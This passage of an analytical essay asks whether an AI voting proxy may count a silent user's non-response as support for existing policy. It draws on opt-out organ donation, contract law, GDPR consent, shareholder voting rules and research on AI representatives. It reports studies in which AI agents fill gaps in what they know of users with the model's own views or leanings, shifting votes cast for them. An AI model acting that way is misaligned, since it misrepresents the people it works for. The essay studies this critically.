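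Williams and Manson explain why the choice between these defences matters. If opt-out rests on presumed consent, the state is guessing at people's attitudes, so it needs evidence that most of them are willing. If it rests on tacit or "deemed" consent, people give permission by staying silent, and polls about donation can't show whether any particular person did so.

MacKay accepts that silence can be valid consent, but only if the person understands what it does, and telling people isn't enough to ensure that. He cites a European survey in which only 28 percent of respondents knew their country's rules on donation and transplantation. In Austria, which has an opt-out system, 19 percent did. *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of Austrians registered as donors at 99.5 percent. If only people who know the rules can consent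 by staying silent, at most about one in five of those donors had consented. The true share could be higher, since a person might know that silence makes her a donor without claiming to know the regulations.

MacKay imagines an Austrian called Peter who saw some of the government's advertisements but didn't pay enough attention to learn that he was a donor. After a fatal accident, surgeons lawfully remove his organs. Saunders answers cases like this with the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. MacKay replies that the principle may protect the surgeons from legal blame but doesn't show that Peter authorised them.

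MacKay's reply seems right, and it applies to software too. Suppose a company explains on page 30 of its terms that a silent user's vote will be cast for existing policy. That might protect the company in court, but if Ana never saw page 30, she wouldn't have authorised the vote.

Den Hartogh's paper also discusses the objection that opt-out is slightly manipulative because it exploits a common weakness in how people make decisions. The same objection would apply to a company that made existing policy the default because it expected few users to change the setting.

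### Acting without consent

Others argue that opt-out systems don't need consent. In *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, Saunders borrows the political philosopher David Estlund's idea that if it would be wrong of someone to refuse consent, it may not matter that she hasn't given it. A person might have a duty to let doctors save lives with organs she can no longer use, but it is hard to see why Ana would have a duty to let anyone vote for a parking rule.

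*In the best interests of the deceased* (Den Hartogh, 2011) considers a comparison with emergency medicine, where doctors treat an unconscious patient in her best interests because they can't ask her and can't wait. Ana's proxy can ask her and can wait, at least until the vote.

England's Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 treats an adult who recorded no decision as having consented, unless someone close to her shows that she would have refused. The Act exempts children, people who have lived in England for less than a year and people who, for a significant period before they died, lacked the capacity to understand the system. Silence from people in these groups is especially likely to fail Simmons's first condition.

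Williams, O'Donovan and Wilkinson (2022) explain in *Presumed Dissent?* that opt-out laws often also exclude particular organs, tissues and purposes. Doctors in England need explicit consent for a face transplant, for example. Even for a kidney, deemed consent allows donation but doesn't require it, and doctors give great weight to the family's views. Den Hartogh notes that relatives make the final decision in almost every country.

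It is uncertain whether opt-out organ donation saves lives, which is the usual justification for counting silence at all. Güntürkün and colleagues compared seven countries that switched to opt-out with 26 that kept opt-in. They estimate that switching raised the number of deceased donors by 18 percent and cut the number of living donors by 62 percent, with no clear change in the total. Their later studies suggest that people under opt-out are more likely to think there are already enough organs. The estimates rest on only seven switches, and patients may still gain overall because a deceased donor can provide two kidneys. But this justification doesn't apply to a proxy deciding whether to abstain on parking, where no lives are at stake.

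### A horse, an auctioneer and a cookie box

In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a well-known English contract case, the court knew what a silent man wanted but still held that he hadn't agreed. Paul Felthouse was trying to buy a horse from his nephew John. After a misunderstanding over the price, he wrote offering to split the difference, and added that if he heard no more he would consider the horse his for £30 15s. John didn't reply, but he told his auctioneer, Bindley, to keep the horse out of a sale of farm stock. Bindley sold it by mistake, and Paul sued him.

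The uncle lost because the horse had never become his. Justice Willes accepted that John had meant to sell it to him. But John hadn't told his uncle so or done anything to bind himself, and the uncle had no right to make him write a letter to avoid a sale. Otherwise, a trader could send out a thousand offers and demand payment from everyone who didn't reply.

American law makes some exceptions. Section 69 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, limits acceptance by silence to a few situations:

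- Someone takes the benefit of a service that she had a reasonable chance to reject, and has reason to know that the provider expects payment.
- The person making the offer has indicated that silence will count as acceptance, and the other person stays silent intending to accept.
- Because of previous dealings or for some other reason, it is reasonable to expect her to speak up if she doesn't want to accept.

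A separate provision covers someone who treats offered goods as her own. These exceptions either prevent unfairness, as when a homeowner watches a roofer work all day and then refuses to pay, or protect someone who had good reason to rely on the silence. The second exception might have bound John Felthouse, who knew what his silence would mean and wanted to sell.

Ana's easy parking doesn't fit the first exception, because she can't turn the benefit down and nobody provides it in return for her vote. The third exception could one day apply to her. If her proxy had sent her a draft of each vote for two years, and she had always corrected the ones she disliked, it could reasonably take her silence about the next draft as some evidence that she accepted it, provided she had seen it.

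European data-protection law is stricter. Under recital 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation, consent requires a clear affirmative act, which rules out "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity". The EU's Court of Justice applied the same standard in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment. Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing cookies, small files that in this case tracked users' browsing for advertising. The court held that a user who didn't untick the box hadn't given valid consent, because nobody could tell whether she had agreed or had failed to read the text beside the box, or even to notice the box.

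The Regulation doesn't require consent for every use of data. For instance, a company may use a customer's address to deliver what she ordered, and a hospital may use a patient's records to save her life. But an organisation that relies on such a reason has to show that it applies, and can't claim the person agreed by doing nothing.

### Votes that shareholders don't cast

Company law deals with a problem closer to Ana's. Many Americans own shares through a broker, which votes the shares as they instruct, but many never send instructions. Rule 452 of the New York Stock Exchange lets the broker vote some of these shares anyway. The broker must first send investors the meeting materials and warn them that it may vote if it hasn't heard from them by a certain date, typically ten days before the meeting. It may not vote if it knows the matter is contested, or if the matter is a merger or anything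 else that might substantially affect shareholders' rights. Approving the company's auditor is the standard example of a vote that qualifies.

The main justification is that a meeting isn't valid unless enough shares are represented, and a company with many silent investors might otherwise struggle to hold one. The exception has since narrowed. Brokers used to vote uninstructed shares in uncontested elections of directors, usually for management's candidates, which gave incumbents votes from investors who had expressed no view. The exchange ended this in 2010, the same year the Dodd-Frank Act barred brokers from voting uninstructed shares on executive pay.

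If Ana's proxy followed Rule 452, it would have to send her the ballot and warn her what it would do, and even then it could vote only on minor, uncontested matters. A proposal to repeal a parking rule would probably be contested.

In 2025 ExxonMobil introduced another way to vote the shares of silent investors. An individual shareholder could sign up once to have her shares voted as the board recommended at every future meeting, either on all matters or on all except contested director elections and major deals that needed shareholder approval. The company promised to remind her every year, and she could leave the programme at any time or override it by voting herself. American rules normally limit a shareholder's proxy to the next annual meeting, but staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission said in September 2025 that they wouldn't object to the programme.

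An investor who joined and then ignored every later meeting would still have authorised the votes, because she had said in advance what her silence would mean. This is much better permission than Rule 452 requires, and it can cover proposals she has never heard of.

However, the only standing instruction Exxon offered was to vote with the board, so an investor who usually disagreed with the board had to keep voting for herself. If a company offered Ana "always support existing policy", but not "always support change" or "always abstain", it would have her permission if she signed up. But it would learn less about her views than if she had picked that instruction from all three, and it would have an interest in not reminding her of the instruction too often.

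## Whether the findings apply to a principal who was never asked

Ana has never answered a question that covers parking, whereas an Exxon investor who signs up to vote with the board has given an answer that covers all her later votes. This sets Ana apart from nearly everyone in the research on defaults. The New Jersey drivers, the Afghan employees and the people who imagined moving to a new state all had a default and a way to leave it. Nobody has offered Ana a default or a way to leave one, and she may not know that the parking rule exists.

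### What is missing from Ana's case

If Ana has never heard of the parking rule, she can't have taken it as advice or been afraid of losing it. The effort of opting out can explain people's inaction only if there was something they could have done. Texans who never looked at another electricity supplier could still have switched suppliers on their own, but Ana had little reason to tell anyone what she thought of the rule before its repeal reached the ballot.

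The research does support a prediction about how Ana would respond if she were asked. If the city wrote to say that it would count her as a vote for the rule unless she objected, she would be more likely to end up on that side than if the letter set no default. Similarly, a letter that made repeal the default would make her more likely to end up on the side of repeal. A proxy trying to predict her response therefore has to choose which letter to imagine, and if it chooses the one that favours existing policy, it has assumed part of the answer.

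People who aren't paying attention usually get whatever the default-setter picked. This finding applies fully to Ana, who is unlikely to change a proxy setting she doesn't know about. It shows how much power the proxy's designers have over her vote, but almost nothing about her opinion of parking.

### What the world can show about the people in it

The best reply is that existing policy gives information about what people want even if Ana never faced a choice. People made the city's rules and have kept them, so the rules probably suit them better than random rules would.

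*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) develops a similar idea for robots. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she hadn't cared about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer that she cares.

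Their algorithm describes each possible state of the room by features, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice gives each feature some weight. For any set of weights, it works out how she would probably have behaved. It assumes that she nearly always takes the best action when the stakes are high and acts almost at random when they are low. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the room as it now is:

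probability of the present state, given the weights = sum of the probabilities of every history that ends in that state, given the weights

The algorithm picks the weights that make the present state most probable.

Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 1 in 2 chance of breaking it on each trip across the room, and Alice has made five trips. The vase's chance of surviving them all was 1 in 32 if she didn't care about it, and close to 1 if she did. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 32, so the intact vase is strong evidence that she cares. If the vase stood in a corner that Alice never passed, it would have survived either way, and the ratio would be 1.

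Shah and colleagues tested a case like the corner vase. When the algorithm was given Alice's starting point, and her route went nowhere near the vase, it assigned almost no weight to broken vases, and the robot broke the vase on its way to the door.

The method is more selective than a rule against all change. In one test, a toy train ran around a track. A robot that Shah and colleagues programmed to avoid any change stepped on the train at once, since a broken train stays in the same place. Their algorithm put no weight on the train's position, because Alice's wishes didn't help to explain it. In another test, a robot using the algorithm found two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more.

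### One voter among many

The robot can learn about Alice from the unbroken vase because she could have broken it. Ana has had hardly any influence on the parking rule. Suppose there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that her vote decided whether the city adopted it, and that otherwise the result was equally likely to go either way. The probability that the rule is in force would then be 50.005 percent if she favoured it and 49.995 percent if she opposed it. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.0002, so the rule, much like the vase in the corner, is almost no evidence of what Ana herself wants.

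The method is also biased towards the current state. Shah and colleagues note that it will very probably give that state the highest score, because it assumes that Alice was trying to reach it, and will then tend to favour doing nothing. This is tolerable for a robot that also has a task to carry out. But a proxy that applied the same reasoning to a city's laws would conclude that the laws suited residents because it had assumed that residents had shaped them to suit themselves.

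The algorithm also needs to know how people's actions change the world. That is simple in a simulated room, but a proxy would need a model of how residents' wishes become parking rules, including the lobbying, the compromises and the issues that never reach the agenda. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used learned models to work backwards from more complicated scenes, and got simulated robots to reproduce a skill from a single state. That state still came from one actor performing the skill as well as possible, unlike parking rules set by a city council.

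The argument is better if we take the rule as evidence about residents in general, and Ana as one of them. Suppose half of all cities like hers have a 60 percent majority for such a rule, and the other half have the same majority against it. Suppose also that 80 percent of cities end up with the policy their majority wants. Given that the rule is in force, there is an 80 percent chance that most residents favour it. The chance that Ana favours it is 0.8 × 60 percent plus 0.2 × 40 percent, or 56 percent.

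So existing policy is some evidence of what Ana wants, and a proxy should use it. But the evidence doesn't come from her silence, and it would be the same for a neighbour who talks about parking every day. A decent survey could easily replace this evidence and would show much more directly what residents think. The repeal proposal is also evidence that some of them no longer like the rule.

The method suits the things Ana does control. If she drives to work and parks outside her building every evening, she probably values finding a space. Even these clues can be ambiguous. In one experiment, the toy train was still running and one of its two batteries was gone. The algorithm couldn't tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or disliked having batteries around. Similarly, if Ana rents a garage, she may have given up on finding a street space, or she may like to keep her car dry.

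### How AI representatives fill the gaps

Researchers have built or proposed several AI representatives, most of which deal with an unaddressed issue by predicting how the person would vote.

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which 30 students trained agents to vote for them. Before the class, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would later be used to test the agents. They then told their agents about their views. The agents matched their students' votes 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. Chance is a weak baseline, because an agent that always voted with the class majority would also have matched at least half of the votes, and probably more.

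Two of the 30 agents got all ten votes right. One student had noticed that her agent kept asking about things she had already covered, so she told it to ask ten questions she would find hard. The other student had his agent argue with him. Luck may have played a part, but it makes sense that an agent learns more by asking about what it doesn't know than by guessing.

Another student asked his agent how it would vote on questions he hadn't answered. It replied that he wanted proposals to make things transparent, not to constrict anything. He had never said this, but the description was exactly right. The agent had inferred it from his other answers, not from his silence, and he could check it only because he had asked.

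Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose something similar for people who own shares through mutual funds. Few of these investors vote, even when they can. When the fund manager Vanguard let some of them choose a voting policy, only 2 percent opted in. A model would estimate the probability that each investor supports each resolution, and the fund could use these probabilities as they are or round each one to a yes or a no.

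Rounding could matter a lot for people like Ana. Suppose a model gives each of 70 silent principals a 51 percent chance of favouring the parking rule. Adding up the probabilities gives 35.7 votes for the rule and 34.3 against, while rounding each one first gives 70 to 0. Fulay and colleagues also recommend asking investors in advance about likely themes, which would leave fewer votes for the model to predict.

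The case for predicting votes is strongest when the same people make decisions together repeatedly. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of 20 voters making 50 decisions in a row, using rules meant to give everyone a fair share of wins over time. They call it naive to assume that absent voters tacitly consent to whatever the others decide. But recording absent voters as approving of nothing also distorted the results. Under one rule, voters gain influence each time they are dissatisfied, so people who were often absent had too much influence when they returned.

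When the simulated voters instead had AI delegates that learned from their past votes, the results stayed fairly close to those with full turnout until people were absent more than half the time. But every voter in the simulation had stable preferences, and the same five features described every option, so a delegate could learn from one decision what a voter would want in the next. Ana's views on taxes and schools are much less useful for predicting her view on parking, and she may not have one.

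Accuracy also depends on the kind of ballot. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, gave older language models personal details about real voters and compared the models' choices with the voters' own. The two matched 84.5 percent of the time in American national elections with two options. When people in the Swiss city of Aarau chose among many local projects, agreement was only 5.7 percent for the actual vote and 28 percent for a survey beforehand. Ana's ballot also has two options, but a person's politics predict her choice of president much better than her view of a two-hour parking limit.

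A proxy could at least record that it doesn't know its principal's view. *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting* (Amanatidis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2024) lets each voter approve a proposal, reject it or have no opinion. Voters can then delegate their votes to someone who agrees with them on enough of the proposals they have considered. If they require agreement on more than half of those, the proposal that wins under a single delegate can, in the worst case, have less true support than the best one by a factor that grows with the number of voters. This can happen even if the delegate knows everyone's true preferences. So a delegate who agrees with Ana on taxes and schools isn't necessarily safe to trust with parking, which she hasn't considered.

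### An agent that can stay out

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) explains that each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and joins a debate on its own initiative only if it judges that it knows enough about the user to represent her. Ana's agent could therefore stay out of a debate on an issue like parking.

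The agent has to make that judgement itself, and it may be too confident. Low and colleagues measured how similar opinions were within the same debate, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without consultation began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who agreed to be interviewed may have had more distinctive views. But the pattern suggests that the model was using its own view to fill gaps in what it knew about people. Longer notes on a user didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

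Habermolt can still make a choice for an agent that has joined a debate. Agents rank the statements in a debate, and when somebody adds a new one, the platform puts it in the middle of each agent's ranking until that agent next checks in. This may favour the statement already in the lead, although Low and colleagues call it an unbiased starting position. If six of nine agents have the leading statement in the top half of their rankings, the new statement starts out losing to it six to three, before any agent has considered it.

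Users can correct anything their agents say, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform had ever revised one. Low and colleagues see this as a sign that people barely use the correction system, rather than that the other 83 approved of what their agents said. In Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys suggest that nobody bothers to check on an agent when the outcome won't change anything.

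### The model's own leanings

The model's views matter if a proxy uses them to fill gaps. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment with simulated voters, votes on contested issues matched the model's own position more often when the model voted in a person's long-term interests than when it predicted her vote. The increase was 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 20 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's support for more immigration, for example, rose from 66 to 98 percent. Votes cast on behalf of Republicans and people on low incomes changed the most.

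Newer models may behave differently from these older ones, but the result shows that a model's leanings don't always favour existing policy. The models in the experiment tended to take liberal positions, and increasing immigration would change current policy.

Language models can also imitate people's attachment to the status quo. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that people making decisions through a chatbot preferred whichever option it presented as the status quo. GPT models told to act like humans reproduced this preference closely, and models told to act with biases exaggerated it. A proxy that tries to behave like a typical person might therefore assume Ana has an attachment to the parking rule, which she can't have because she doesn't know it exists.

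*CogBias* (2026) distinguishes this status quo bias from omission bias, which is the tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. Status quo bias would push a proxy to vote for the parking rule, while omission bias might push it to abstain.

A model may also stick to an answer just because it gave that answer before. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model was more reluctant to change its mind when it could see its own earlier answer. This reluctance disappeared when the researchers told it that the answer came from another model. A developer who wants a proxy to check its draft vote might therefore do better to present the draft as someone else's.

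Developers could test for status quo bias. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) scores a model as fully biased if it keeps the current option even when another has a higher expected value. To adapt this for voting, a developer could give a proxy the same facts about Ana and the two parking policies each time, changing only which policy is in force. If the proxy always votes for the policy in force, and nothing suggests that Ana knows which one that is, its preference for the current policy comes from the model.

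### Counting a hundred votes

Suppose 100 people in Ana's city use the proxy. Thirty have stated a view on the parking rule, 18 for repeal and 12 for keeping it. The other 70 are silent. The result depends on what the proxies do with those 70 votes and on the threshold for repeal.

| What proxies do for the 70 silent principals | Votes for repeal | Votes for the rule | Needs a majority of votes on the question | Needs a majority of all 100 voters |
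|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count silence as acceptance | 18 | 82 | Fails | Fails |
| Abstain | 18 | 12 | Passes | Fails |
| Split the silent evenly | 53 | 47 | Passes | Passes |

If the proxies count silence as acceptance, repeal would lose by 70 to 30 even if all 30 people who spoke had wanted it. Without proxies, most of the silent 70 would probably not have voted on the question, and those who did vote would have decided it. A widely used proxy with this rule would therefore make every law harder to repeal, because more than half of all users would have to say they wanted repeal.

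If repeal needs only a majority of the votes on the question, the rule survives an accurate count of everyone's views only if at least 38 of the silent 70 (about 54 percent) favour it. The earlier estimate of 56 percent, based on the rule being in force, would be just enough to keep it.

But the proxies also have evidence from the 30 people who spoke, 18 of whom want repeal. If those 30 are a fair sample of the city, the chance that most residents favour the rule drops from 80 to 26 percent, and the chance that a silent resident favours it drops from 56 to 45 percent. Repeal would then win by about 56 to 44.

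The 30 may not be a fair sample, since opponents of a rule have more reason to speak up. Assuming all 100 have a view, most of them favour the rule only if opponents were more than one and a half times as likely as supporters to speak up. That could easily be true, but it needs evidence.

If repeal needs a majority of all 100 voters, as a constitutional amendment would in Minnesota, 18 votes aren't nearly enough, and abstaining has the same effect as voting to keep the existing policy. If the 70 had stayed at home, only 30 people would have voted, and the 18 would have been a majority. When proxies cast ballots for the 70 on taxes and schools but leave parking blank, they raise the number of votes needed for repeal from 16 to 51.

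Splitting the silent votes evenly would remove that advantage for existing policy, but 35 of the 53 votes for repeal would then come from people who never asked for it.

### Abstaining, asking and inferring

The costs of abstaining, asking her and inferring a view from her silence depend on why Ana is silent.

| Why Ana is silent | If the proxy abstains | If it asks her | If it infers support for the rule |
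|---|---|---|---|
| She trusts the council | The council's advice loses a vote she would have given it | It learns whose advice she wants to follow | It may back an old rule that the council now wants to repeal |
| She hasn't paid attention, or forming a view takes too much effort | She loses little if she has nothing at stake, and possibly a lot if she never noticed the issue | She finds out about the vote and can answer easily, but still has to form a view | It is wrong nearly half the time if opinion is evenly divided |
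| She would hate to lose what the rule gives her | She has no vote against the loss | It can find out what she values | It protects her, but only if the attachment is real |

Abstaining avoids attributing to Ana a view she hasn't stated, but it leaves decisions to people who have the time and confidence to state theirs. If the people who lack that time and confidence are mostly poorer or busier, as Berinsky's work on welfare suggests, abstaining will tend to exclude the same people repeatedly.

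Inferring preferences is the only way to give every silent person a vote on every issue. It is more defensible when the proxy relies on what Ana has said about related matters than when it relies on her silence. Even a good prediction may not be enough to justify voting for her. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) argues that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, because people who disagree deeply need a fair and transparent way to settle their differences and because some parts of democracy have value in themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation article, which is much more favourable to AI representatives, also accepts that learning what someone would prefer is a long way from having a mandate to act for her.

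Asking is the only one of the three that can reveal why Ana was silent, and it makes stating a view almost effortless. But the question can create the effects the proxy is trying to avoid. If the proxy asks, "The council recommends keeping the two-hour limit. Do you agree?", it gives her advice to follow. If it asks, "Do you want to lose the two-hour limit?", it makes the rule her reference point, so that repeal counts as a loss. If it tells her it will support the rule unless she objects, it gives her a new default.

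A question can also steer her without mentioning either policy. Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards the ban just after answering a question about children's mental health, but against it after one about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

Being represented can change people's views too. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people divide a budget for AI safety in three ways. When an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in a discussion, their own preferred budgets moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points. The change could have come from the interview, the discussion or the result. The average change was slightly larger, at 15.4 points, when people took part in the discussion themselves.

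Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part directly, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. So people don't necessarily mind being consulted. But these participants had signed up through a research website to answer questions. Habermolt's users, few of whom ever corrected their agents, may be a better guide to how often Ana would reply.

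A proxy can limit the burden by choosing its questions carefully. Answering questions on 40 ballot measures, at half a minute each, would take Ana 20 minutes. The proxy could ask first about the measures likely to affect her most and those on which the people who have spoken are closely divided. It could also describe what each parking policy would do without recommending either, and let her answer that she has no view.

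If Ana reads the question and doesn't reply, she has at least had her first chance to speak. The vote is on Friday whether or not she answers.
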